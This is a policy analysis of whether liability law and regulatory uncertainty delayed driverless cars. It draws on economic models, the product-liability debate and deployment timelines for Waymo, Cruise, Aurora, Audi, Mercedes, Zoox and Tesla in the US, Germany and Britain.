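If a safer machine arrives late, some people die who would otherwise have lived. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) tried to estimate how many by comparing a policy of allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with a policy of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In the first, people can buy automated cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars improve quickly because they encounter more situations on the road, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer. They account for 80% of all miles driven in the US after 40 years, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second scenario, regulators insist on near perfection and the cars go on sale in 2040. Buyers trust them more, and they reach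 80% of miles driven in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives, 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

Automated cars become nearly perfect only five years later in the second scenario than in the first, so much of the difference comes from the time people take to replace their cars. A nation that starts in 2040 has few automated cars in 2045, however good they are. Slow replacement also keeps the early benefits modest. The report estimated that the permissive policy would save thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

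These are projections, and no consumer could buy such a car in 2020. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios in all, with different assumptions about how fast the cars improve, how quickly people adopt them and how much more people drive. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them. (Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles; RAND states that he had no influence on the work.) The results depend on the assumption that cars learn mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. If they can learn as much from simulation and small test fleets, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths.

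The delay in the second scenario comes from requiring advance approval under a very high standard. Kalra and Groves do not model lawsuits, and their figures would be the same if the cars had arrived late for any other reason. They estimate the harm from delay but do not show that legal uncertainty caused any of it.

Their permissive policy does make the problem Marchant and Lindor described easier to see. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars 10% safer than human drivers had done all the driving, about 33,000 people would still have died, and the relatives of nearly all of them would have had a manufacturer to sue. Companies would find it hard to defend those cases by citing the roughly 4,000 lives saved, because nobody could identify the people who would otherwise have died.

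Both researchers worried about public trust. Kalra said a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", even if the car was relatively safe. She thought the best time to launch was probably somewhere between when the cars were slightly better than average and when they were nearly perfect. Groves warned, in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, that the public might put the whole technology "on ice for 20 years". That would be as long as the delay in the second scenario, and the early deaths would already have occurred. The estimate of lives saved therefore depends on the rollout continuing after the first fatal crashes.

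There is also a moral objection. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a surgeon who sees the victims of ordinary crashes and wants driverless cars soon, and someone who co-wrote the book *Driving Intelligence* and says that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. The people overseeing a drug trial also look at deaths among patients who did not get the drug, so the comparison is less damaging than it sounds. However, unlike trial patients, pedestrians have not agreed to take part.

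A regulator who accepted all of this would still need a way to tell when a car had become 10% safer than a human driver. Kalra and Groves said in 2017 that there was no accepted way to do so. Without one, even a permissive rule leaves developers unsure when they may launch.

### A model in which the maker chooses when to launch

*Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2020) models the developer's decision directly and, unlike De Chiara and colleagues' model, lets the developer choose when to launch. Heavier liability looks much worse as a result.

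In their model one company, the innovator, can develop an automated car and sell it alongside ordinary cars. It decides continuously how much to invest in safety, when to begin selling and what price to charge. Its investment builds up a stock of safety knowledge, S, which starts at zero and loses 7% of its value a year unless the company maintains it. Investing quickly costs disproportionately more than investing slowly. The number of accidents per car per year is

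α(S) = 0.12 / (0.05 + S).

A hundred automated cars have about 11 accidents a year when S is 1, about 6 when S is 2, and about 4 when S is 3, so each further unit of knowledge prevents fewer accidents than the last. A hundred ordinary cars have 7.4 accidents a year, based on American insurance claims, and automated cars match that rate when S reaches about 1.57.

Each accident does $39,200 of harm. The innovator pays a fixed share of this, however careful it was, and the car's owner bears the rest. If the share is 29% and the car is as safe as an ordinary one, the innovator can expect to pay about $8,900 over the life of each car it sells, compared with the $34,800 that an ordinary car costs.

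Dawid and Muehlheusser assume that car owners ignore part of the harm they are liable for, since many have too little insurance or money to pay for it. If owners took full account of that harm, the division of liability wouldn't matter, because the car's price would adjust to offset any change. An owner liable for the whole $39,200 acts as if it were about $22,000. When the innovator pays 29%, the owner and innovator together take account of about $29,200, while the owner of an ordinary car still counts only $22,000. The innovator's liability therefore makes the automated car more expensive relative to an ordinary car that causes the same harm, much as liability did in De Chiara and colleagues' analysis when only the robot's maker was strictly liable.

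The innovator has two reasons to make its car safer. It will pay less liability on each car it sells, and it will sell more cars, or charge more for them, because buyers face fewer accidents. Leaving out some constants, the benefit to the innovator of a small reduction in the accident rate is

share × harm × Q + M × K.

Q is the number of cars the company expects to sell from now on, with later sales counting for less. M is the profit it expects on them, and K measures how strongly demand responds to safety.

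When the innovator bears a larger share of liability, it saves more by making each car safer, but the total saving is proportional to the number of cars it expects to sell, which is small when the launch is years away. The larger share also makes it charge more and launch later, so it expects fewer sales, and it earns less on each car. Buyers care less about safety when somebody else pays for more of the accidents. In the early years these losses outweigh the gain, and the innovator invests less. Later, when it is selling many cars, the savings add up and heavier liability leads it to invest more.

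Dawid and Muehlheusser fitted the model to the American car market and solved it on a computer. In the model, the company never develops the car if its share of liability is above 0.29. Below that, a larger share means a safer car in the long run but a slower start. For roughly the first eight years, safety is highest with no liability at all. At 0.29, the highest share at which the company still develops the car, it takes about 20 years to produce the safest car.

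The accident rates at launch, which follow from their figures, are surprising.

| Car | Accidents per 100 cars per year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 7.4 |
| First automated cars, no liability | 12.0 |
| First automated cars, innovator pays 29% | 9.0 |
| First automated cars, best negligence standard | 8.5 |

In each case the first automated cars crash more often than ordinary ones, but some people want them enough to buy them anyway. The innovator that pays 29% launches after a little over seven years. By then, an innovator with no liability would be selling a car that crashed less often than an ordinary one, because having customers gave it a reason to keep investing. But it would have sold more dangerous cars along the way. Dawid and Muehlheusser count that harm and still find that, under this kind of rule, society does best when the makers of automated cars carry no more liability than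 the makers of ordinary ones.

In this analysis, a negligence rule gives a better result. The innovator pays for all the harm if its car falls short of a known standard and for none if the car meets it. The innovator therefore hurries to meet the standard and escape liability, and safety improves faster in the early years instead of more slowly. If the standard is very high, the innovator will even start selling before the car meets it and pay for every accident until it does. Requiring the car to meet a minimum safety standard before sale has much the same effect. Neither rule makes the car safer in the long run than it would be with no liability, and both postpone the launch as they become stricter. They do more to reduce the delay in improving safety than the delay in reaching the market.

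### How much depends on the assumptions

Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on the cost of safety research and chose values that ensured a threshold would exist, so the figure of 0.29 is not an estimate of how much liability the car industry can bear. They prove that, however much of the accident costs it must pay, the company develops the car if research is cheap enough and never does if research is expensive enough. The eight and twenty years come from the same chosen values.

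Waymo is hard to reconcile with a low threshold, because it accepts liability for its whole fleet, including, according to Changing Lanes, the cars Uber manages. But Waymo sells rides rather than cars, and its parent company could afford to lose money for years. A smaller company facing the same liability might have given up, as the model predicts.

The model also has only one innovator. A company with competitors would risk losing customers by waiting, so it might launch sooner with a less safe car. Competition would also cut the profits that pay for research. Either effect could change the ranking of the rules. The model also assumes that a car's accident rate never changes after it is sold, but real makers can update the software in cars already on the road. This gives a maker with many cars in use another reason to improve them, and accounting for it should make heavy liability look somewhat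 better than it does here.

The model's main limitation as evidence that legal uncertainty causes delay is that its innovator faces no such uncertainty. The innovator knows from the first day what share it will pay and that the share will never change. The model doesn't cover a company that thinks the share might turn out to be zero or a half. Such a company might stop investing, or it might continue cautiously until a court gave it a better idea of its share.

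The negligence result gives the best hint of what uncertainty might do. The innovator hurries because it knows exactly how safe its car must be to escape liability. If it had to guess at the standard, no level of safety would eliminate its liability, and it may take too much care or too little, as Calfee and Craswell described. A regulator could restore the incentive to hurry by publishing a standard that courts agreed to follow.

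## Two other answers: developers move away, or the law matters little

A developer that finds the rules at home too strict or too vague can take its machine elsewhere. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who favours light regulation, calls this "innovation arbitrage". In Mercatus Center's *The Economist on Innovation Arbitrage*, he defines it as the movement of ideas, innovations or operations to places whose laws are more hospitable to entrepreneurs. In Technology Liberation Front's *Global Innovation Arbitrage* (2016), he endorsed a newspaper columnist's warning that if American regulators insisted on approving driverless cars before sale, Singapore was more likely to win the race than Detroit or Silicon Valley.

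Owens (2025) also warns that development could shift overseas, but to countries whose requirements are "more certain". A country with demanding but clear rules may therefore gain developers if Owens is right, whereas Thierer's argument implies that it will lose them.

American states compete with each other too. States that pass laws on driverless cars tend to accommodate developers because lawmakers often believe they are in competition, according to The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2021). When Uber moved its test cars out of San Francisco in December 2016, Arizona's governor welcomed them, saying "California may not want you, but we do", Quartz reported. Such a move mostly changes which permits a firm needs, and anyone its cars injure in the new state can still sue. Moves between states are therefore better evidence of how developers respond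 to prior approval than of how they respond to liability.

### Competition between places

The optimists argue that nobody knows beforehand which rules will suit a new machine. If fifty states try different rules, a bad one harms a single state and the others can copy a good one. Strumpf (2002) models a version of this argument in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* In the model, a central government can try only one policy at a time, while local governments can try several at once, and each may learn more from trying its own policy than from copying a neighbour. The Goldwater Institute's *Arizona — not China — is the best place for Tesla’s self-driving future* (2025) describes Phoenix as the national proving ground for driverless cars.

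On this view, we should expect firms to go where the rules are clear and the officials helpful, which won't always be the place with the fewest rules. We should also expect them to behave carefully there, because a bad crash could end local support. Their safety record should then give stricter places a reason to allow the machines.

The pessimists expect what Swire describes as a race to the bottom, in which states lower their standards too far to attract industry. Suppose a testing programme is worth $10 million to the state that hosts it, and the expected harm to residents is $2 million under strict rules and $5 million under lax ones. The developer chooses the state with looser rules, or splits the programme evenly between two states if their rules are the same. If both are strict, each gains a net $4 million. A state that loosens its rules alone takes the whole programme and gains $5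 million, while the other gets nothing. So both loosen, and each ends up with $2.5 million.

If states behave this way, firms will go where officials require the least, spend less on precautions there and keep what they learn to themselves. Pedestrians who never agreed to take part will bear much of the risk. After Elaine Herzberg's death in Arizona, Insurance Journal (2018) quoted a critic who said "When there's no sheriff in town, people get killed" and wanted a national moratorium on public tests.

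Revesz, a legal scholar, asks why competition between states should be harmful when competition between sellers of ordinary goods is not. A state sells developers the right to locate there, and a sensible seller doesn't sell below cost. Suppose lax rules save the developer in the example above only $1 million. A state would then do better to keep its strict rules and offer a tax break worth slightly more than that. It would win the whole programme and gain nearly $7 million. The states would compete over tax breaks, and their residents would be no less safe.

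This reply depends on officials giving injuries to residents as much weight as new jobs. A governor who gets credit for the jobs and little blame for the crashes may loosen the rules anyway. The reply also fails when the harm falls on people in other states, an exception Revesz accepts in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*. Most crashes in a road test happen in the state that allowed it, but a company that developed its software under lax rules can later sell it in other states.

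Most of the evidence on whether such races happen comes from pollution control. An article by the political scientist David Konisky, covering 1985 to 2000, cast some doubt on the idea, according to Good Authority. More recently, Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution, and found that states did respond to one another as the theory predicts. Yet The American Prospect (2001) called the evidence "overwhelming" that businesses rarely choose a location based on the strength of its environmental laws.

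These findings are compatible, because officials may relax enforcement for fear of losing firms that were never going to leave. Test fleets are easier to move than mines or factories. Uber sent its cars to Arizona by lorry the day after it stopped its San Francisco pilot. Environmental studies may therefore understate how readily robot developers move.

### Whether the lessons come back

A state that allows a risky trial bears the accidents and the political blame, while other states can watch without bearing either. Wiseman and Owen's *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* gives this and officials' dislike of risk as reasons why states experiment less than people assume.

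Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, find a further problem. In their model, states want different things and choose both whether to try a policy and which one. It would be best for everyone if they chose fairly similar policies, since each could then use the others' results. Left to themselves, they choose dissimilar ones, because a state whose policy is of little use to its neighbours gives them less reason to wait for its results. The states therefore learn less from one another than they could.

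Callander and Harstad's remedy is for the national government to let states experiment first and harmonise their policies afterwards. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) gives the example of American health reform, which drew on the approach Massachusetts had already tried. For driverless cars, this would mean delaying preemption until the states had something to compare. The drawback is that developers must deal with many sets of rules in the meantime. Mallinson's *Future of AI Is in the States* uses state laws on driverless cars to show how fragmented such rules have become.

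These models are about what governments learn from trying out rules. A company that tests how its car handles a left turn keeps what it learns in its software, wherever it runs the test. The public learns from the test only if the company reports its crashes and mileage, by law or by choice. A permissive state that doesn't require reports could therefore help a developer improve its car without helping any other state decide whether to allow the car.

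### Whether lawsuits add much

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that lawsuits make widely sold products much safer. A maker whose product hurts its customers loses sales, and regulators often require precautions anyway, so the benefit of lawsuits is only the safety they add beyond this. Carmakers, for example, fitted many cars with electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, before the government required it, apparently because buyers wanted it. Liability could still matter when neither buyers nor regulators understand the value of a precaution, such as a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones.

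Those who think the law matters little draw on studies of three products from the years when American product liability expanded. Makers of light aircraft spent $24 million on claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for decades, and it fell more slowly after liability became stricter. Lawsuits against makers of a childhood vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. For cars, John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, and concluded that liability had never been necessary for the improvements that followed, though it had sometimes brought them about sooner.

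Polinsky and Shavell weigh these small benefits against the cost of the system. The two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the studies measure what happened when courts moved from negligence to liability for defects, and that none of them shows how safe products would be if nobody could sue. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual. An aircraft that can't stay in the air is useless as well as dangerous, so its maker would work hard on safety under any law. And pressure from lawsuits is hard to separate from pressure from customers and regulators, because a lawsuit can uncover the facts that alarm them.

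Goldberg and Zipursky also cite a 1983 study in which George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large firms. Liability influenced the firms' design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, but it often gave no clear direction. One would expect this from uncertain law, which puts engineers under strong pressure to do something but gives them little information about what to do.

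Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that they never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They point out that Goldberg and Zipursky cite no study finding that product liability reduced accident rates and don't discuss its legal costs. The executives' answers don't show such a reduction either, because a firm can worry a great deal about lawsuits without making its products safer.

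The evidence therefore gives reason to doubt that moving robot makers from negligence to strict liability would prevent many injuries. But it is almost no help in predicting what would happen if a legislature gave them immunity. It also doesn't isolate the effect of legal uncertainty, and Polinsky and Shavell's argument would hold even if courts applied the law without bias or systematic error.

They make an important exception for harm to strangers. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose in the quarter after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Pedestrians and cyclists are not a driverless car company's customers, so the case for liability is much stronger when a car hits one of them than when it injures a passenger. This difference may matter less for driverless car companies than for pizza parlours,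 since passengers may not trust a car that runs people over, and a regulator can withdraw its permit.

Evidence from familiar products may also be a poor guide to new ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that courts find innovative products harder to judge and may be biased against unfamiliar risks, even when a new product is safer than the old one. So liability could discourage new machines even if it does little to improve established ones.

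### A cost of a few cents a mile

Like Marchant and Lindor, Smith expects makers to pay a larger share of a smaller total crash cost, but he thinks the industry could afford it. For his estimate, he assumes that every car in America drives itself, that crashes would cost society $975 billion a year without automation, and that the industry would pay 54% of whatever cost remained. If automation halved the cost of crashes, the industry would owe about $263 billion a year. Spread over 3.15 trillion miles, that is about 8 cents a mile. If the companies recovered it from the 17.5 million people who buy a new car each year, each buyer would pay about $15,000.

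| Reduction in crash costs | Added to each new car sold | Added to each mile of a ride service | Per mile, less today's average liability insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | 17 cents | 12 cents |
| 20% | $24,000 | 13 cents | 9 cents |
| 50% | $15,000 | 8 cents | 4 cents |
| 80% | $6,000 | 3 cents | 1 cent saved |

The total cost is the same whether companies sell cars or rides. The price of a car looks alarming because one year's buyers of new cars would be paying for crashes involving all 260 million cars on the road. The cost of fuel has varied between 8 and 18 cents a mile since 1990 with little effect on how much Americans drive. Smith admits that the comparison is imperfect, because someone who must get to work doesn't have to take an automated taxi.

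Selling rides also makes legal uncertainty easier to manage, because a company that charges by the mile can raise its fare by 5 cents a mile as soon as it learns how courts are treating its crashes. If a company instead sells a car with $6,000 added to the price to cover liability, and later finds that it should have added $15,000, it can't collect the difference from the buyer.

Smith calls his figures extremely rough. The 54% is close to arbitrary, and the true cost could be many times higher or lower. An average also doesn't show the danger that one large verdict poses to a small company. For example, car rental companies told Congress that liability for their customers' driving had put hundreds of small operators out of business. Smith finds this claim extreme, because one major company had put its liability settlements at 8 to 11% of revenue. That is about the share of motoring costs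 that an ordinary driver spends on liability insurance. But a large company's ability to absorb that cost doesn't show that small ones could.

### Machines that were not ready

If liability was affordable, driverless cars may have been late because they didn't drive well enough. Smith suggests a test in which a developer that blames the law for holding it back shows the public a production-ready system and promises to release it if, and only if, particular liability rules change. He observes that Volvo, Google and Daimler instead said they would accept liability, though he thinks they were largely acknowledging what the law already required.

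The test can't detect projects that investors abandoned years earlier for fear of ruinous lawsuits, because those projects never produced a system to show. Whether a car is "ready" also depends partly on whether courts will compare it with a human driver or with the best its sensors allow, and the Herzberg settlement left that question open. Developers who fear the stricter comparison may spend years on improvements that look like ordinary technical work but that they would have left until after the launch under a clearer or more lenient standard.

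### Questions that the record can answer

The four answers are that the law made machines safer, delayed them, drove developers elsewhere or made little difference. They lead to different expectations about five things.

- Did permissive places deploy sooner? If the law caused the delay, the same firm should have launched a similar machine earlier where permits were easier to get or liability was lighter. If the engineering caused it, launches should have slipped in permissive and strict places alike.
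- Did firms facing more liability build safer machines? Villasenor and the trial lawyers would expect fewer injuries per mile or per operation. Polinsky and Shavell would expect little difference where the victims are customers. A firm may also accept liability because its machine is already safe, so it matters whether the acceptance or the safety came first.
- What happened where developers moved? The optimists need evidence that firms took as much care there as at home, and that other places learned from the results. Weaker supervision, more injuries or missing data would support the pessimists.
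- Did products change after lawsuits? A redesign that followed a verdict, with no recall or new regulation to explain it, would be good evidence that liability improves safety. A maker might instead add a warning label, settle and change nothing, or withdraw the product.
- Did ethical criticism alter designs? Ethicists, commissions, journalists and the public can put pressure on a developer without any power to make it pay. If engineers changed a machine in response, legal liability was not the only pressure that counted. If companies only published principles, the criticism did little for safety.

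## Was the law what held back the driverless car?

Arizona allowed driverless cars on its roads years before any company had one good enough to offer the public. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order telling state agencies to support self-driving vehicles, and testers needed little more than the registration and insurance that any car needs. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, five years and two months after the order.

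### California wrote rules and Arizona mostly didn't

California took a slower and more formal route. A September 2012 statute required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules. The rules for tests with a trained driver at the wheel took effect in September 2014, and those for cars with nobody at the wheel in April 2018. For the 43 months in between, no company could legally test a car with nobody at the wheel on California roads.

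In October 2017 Waymo began driving without anyone behind the wheel in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, six months before it could have done so in its home state of California. But Phoenix didn't get a driverless service that anyone could use until three years later. When Waymo started charging for rides there in December 2018, an employee still sat at the wheel on nearly every trip. Steve Mahan, who is blind, had already ridden alone through Austin in a Google car in October 2015, so the technology could handle a chosen route five years before it could take ordinary customers where they wanted to go.

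In San Francisco, the public first rode in cars without a driver in February 2022, when Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began offering free late-night rides. Cruise began charging that June. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger carriers, let both Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides throughout the city at all hours.

Waymo sold driverless rides in Phoenix 34 months before it could sell them in San Francisco. California's rules delayed it by at most that long, and probably by much less, because San Francisco is denser, foggier and hillier than Phoenix. Waymo applied for the final permit in December 2022 and waited eight months for an answer. Arizona, the more permissive state, got the service sooner, as one would expect if permits mattered, but Waymo still took 62 months to launch there, even though it had almost no approvals to wait for.

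Ducey's order gave permission to operate but did nothing about lawsuits, so Waymo still had reason to fear a jury. The employee at the wheel is evidence that this fear didn't cause the delay. An employer generally pays for its driver's carelessness, so keeping a person in the car reduced Waymo's legal costs mainly by preventing crashes. Waymo kept paying drivers because the car still needed help. The dates can't rule out that fear of a verdict raised the standard Waymo set itself before removing them.

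### Forecasts that failed in permissive states too

Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said at the signing of California's statute in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years, but it took eight. Ford promised in August 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021, and in October 2022 it gave up on Argo AI, the company developing the software. General Motors planned a driverless taxi service in a big city for 2019, then postponed it that July. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla's first few robotaxis carried passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat.

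Musk added that regulators would have to approve, but several states loosened their laws around the time of these forecasts. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let cars operate with no human aboard and stopped cities from adding their own rules. Florida, where Ford was testing in Miami, did something similar in 2019. The companies were late everywhere. If permits had been the main obstacle, they should have been roughly on time in Texas and Florida and late in California.

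Forecasts like these also help raise money, so a missed one partly reflects how optimistic the executive wanted to sound. The size of the fleets is better evidence. A year after Tesla launched its robotaxis, it had fewer than 100 in all of Texas, according to *Robotaxi或迎历史性松绑 美国拟取消刹车踏板硬性规定* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Texas required no special authorisation for nearly all of that year.

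Since late May 2026, Texas has required operators of autonomous vehicles to have authorisation from its Department of Motor Vehicles and a camera on board, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The department can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation, and the public can file complaints. The legislature passed the law in 2025, and driverless taxis were already operating in the state when it took effect. A developer that chooses a state for its loose rules can't assume those rules will last.

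### Trucks in Texas and California

The 2017 Texas law also covered trucks. Aurora, founded that year, started hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in the spring of 2025, about 92 months after the law took effect. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat, which no official had required, because the truck's manufacturer had asked it to.

California's 2018 rules for driverless vehicles excluded heavy trucks, so the law was an obstacle there. The state has since written new rules. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the California branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the Department of Motor Vehicles over them in August 2026. The industry argues that driverless trucks will save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, while critics say they are dangerous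 and will take people's jobs. The suit challenges the rules rather than seeking compensation for a crash, so any delay it causes will come from a lack of permission, not from liability.

The federal government, by contrast, is pushing for wider use of autonomous trucks. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes a clearer path to it from limited deployments. Even if California had allowed heavy driverless trucks from the start, the Texas dates suggest that it would have had none to license before about 2025. The exclusion was in force for eight years but delayed driverless freight for Californian hauliers by perhaps only one or two.

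### A system that Audi never switched on

Smith's test for developers that blame the law was whether they could show the public a finished system, and Audi came close to passing it. In July 2017 it presented an A8 saloon with a "traffic jam pilot", which would drive by itself at up to 60 km/h on divided motorways while the driver did something else. A German law that had taken effect three weeks earlier allowed drivers of such cars to take their attention off the road, as long as they stayed ready to take over.

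The same law doubled the cap on compensation for deaths and injuries to €10 million when an automated system was driving. The car's keeper, usually its owner, remained strictly liable, so it was fairly clear whom a crash victim in Germany could claim from.

Audi lacked approval. New car models in Europe must satisfy technical regulations that governments negotiate at the United Nations, and the one on steering had no category for a car that steers itself through traffic with the driver's hands off the wheel. A regulation that allowed this took effect in January 2021, 42 months after Audi's presentation. Audi had already announced in the spring of 2020 that it would never activate the system in that generation of the A8, although it had sold cars with the laser scanner the system needed.

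This is the best example of the law keeping a car feature from buyers, but two facts cast doubt on it. Nobody outside Audi established that the system was ready. Audi also dropped it only about two months before governments adopted the new regulation, when the industry already knew roughly what the regulation would require. The A8 was halfway through its production life, so adapting it may not have been worth the money. The missing regulation explains why Audi waited until 2020, but it doesn't fully explain why Audi then dropped the system.

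The new regulation also settled how much warning a car should give before a human has to take over, a question Villasenor had raised about design defects. Engineers could now design for a specific number, because the car must wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond before it begins an emergency procedure to stop safely, except where there is immediate danger.

Mercedes obtained approval for its Drive Pilot system in December 2021 and began selling it in Germany in May 2022, 16 months after the UN regulation took effect. Here a clear rule does seem to have brought a product to market quickly. But the system was not very useful. It cost about €5,000 and worked only on motorways, in good weather, at up to 60 km/h. The regulation raised its speed limit to 130 km/h in January 2023, but Mercedes took until 2025 to reach 95 km/h, so the law allowed higher speeds than the system offered.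 In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to build, and promoted a driver-assistance system instead.

Germany went further in July 2021 with a law that allows cars with no driver in approved areas, provided a person supervises them remotely. Four years later, Volkswagen's self-driving vans in Hamburg still carried safety drivers. By then, people in Phoenix had been taking driverless taxis for almost five years under a governor's order and ordinary American injury law, which gave developers much less guidance than the German statute.

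### Britain decided who answers before it had the cars

Britain has perhaps the clearest answer on who is responsible. The 2018 act that Tabarrok admires already required the insurer to pay the victim first, but only for vehicles on a government list, which was empty when ministers published it in April 2022.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act of May 2024, a company must take on legal responsibility for how a car drives before the car can count as self-driving. While the system is in control, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving, but they still have duties such as carrying insurance. If no one is in the driving seat, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The car must be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. That standard is higher than the average driver's, but ministers have to spell out what it means.

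Most of this depends on regulations that ministers have to write. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, at least 38 months after Parliament passed the act. In June 2025 it brought forward one part, a permit scheme for small trials of driverless taxis and buses, to the spring of 2026.

A developer could therefore know in 2024 who would be liable for a crash in Britain and still be unable to put a car on sale there. Baker and Raskolnikov may be right that large firms prefer clear rules to favourable ones, but firms don't necessarily come wherever the rules are clear. Britain's 2018 law didn't attract any cars eligible for the list, and nobody yet had one to offer.

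### Ten years and a brake pedal

US law held back companies most when they wanted to remove the steering wheel and pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal safety standards on the assumption that a car has a human driver, and its brake standard requires a foot control. Waymo avoided the problem by fitting its equipment to ordinary cars.

In February 2016, NHTSA answered a 2015 inquiry from Google by saying that it could treat the software as the "driver". But the standard required a foot-operated brake, so the agency would have to change the standard or grant an exemption. It proposed the change in June 2026, ten years and four months later, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). The proposal would keep the requirements on how quickly a car must stop.

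General Motors asked in February 2022 for permission to deploy the Origin, a shuttle without manual controls, and abandoned it 29 months later without having received a decision. 财联社 attributes the cancellation partly to uncertainty about approval. General Motors also expected to save money by using an ordinary car instead, so it might have abandoned the shuttle even under better rules.

Zoox lasted longer, and in 2022 it declared that its robotaxi, a carriage with two rows of seats facing each other, met the federal standards. Tesla later did the same for its Cybercab, although Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, presents Zoox as the company that asked permission and Tesla as the one that didn't. NHTSA examined Zoox's claim for more than two years, then closed the matter in August 2025 by granting an exemption that let Zoox demonstrate the vehicle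 on public roads but not charge for rides (Inland News Today, *Amazon’s Zoox to begin charging for rides in Las Vegas*, 2026).

Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas that September. NHTSA granted the commercial exemption on 29 July 2026, and the company planned to start charging the following month, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Zoox therefore ran a working service for about 11 months without permission to charge for it. Passengers could ride free in the meantime, so the delay hurt Zoox more than it hurt them.

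Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reports that the exemption lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years but not sell any to the public. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA can change these conditions as it learns how the vehicles behave, or withdraw the exemption. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time, so the limit was not yet holding it back. It still needed state and local approval to charge fares in other places.

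Tesla launched the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026 without an exemption from federal safety standards. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, and its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), covers an estimated 1,000 cars. Tesla had certified the car itself, as carmakers normally do. The dispute is over whether it could also decide that some standards don't apply to a car without human controls. Tesla insists that they don't, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026).

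A week later NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which it had to answer under oath. The agency asked how the car met the foot-brake requirement, what it did about mirrors and whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify it. Tesla wanted eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It answered but marked the whole file confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). There was no further news of the investigation by 3 December, when the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) that Tesla had extended the service to Dallas and planned to open in Miami on 10 December.

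Two companies faced the same doubtful rule. One spent years seeking approval, while Tesla acted on its own reading and had paying passengers about a month after the other did. The uncertainty delayed the company that waited for an answer but had little visible effect on Tesla, which was willing to risk a recall. NHTSA can still demand one if it decides that Tesla's certification was wrong, and that could take the cars off the road because pedals and a steering wheel can't be added cheaply. But the agency is already rewriting the standard, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, expected to issue final rules before long. If they arrive before any such decision, Tesla will have gained several months by not asking.

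The dates in these cases allow a rough comparison between machines that waited for the law and laws that waited for a machine.

| Case | Permission took effect | System shown or in service | Months between | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix | August 2015 | October 2020, public driverless rides | 62 | Permission |
| Cruise, San Francisco | April 2018 | February 2022, free public rides | 46 | Permission |
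| Aurora trucks, Texas | September 2017 | May 2025, driverless freight | 92 | Permission |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | January 2021 | May 2022, on sale | 16 | Permission |
| Audi traffic jam pilot, Germany | January 2021 | July 2017, shown but never activated | 42 | Machine |
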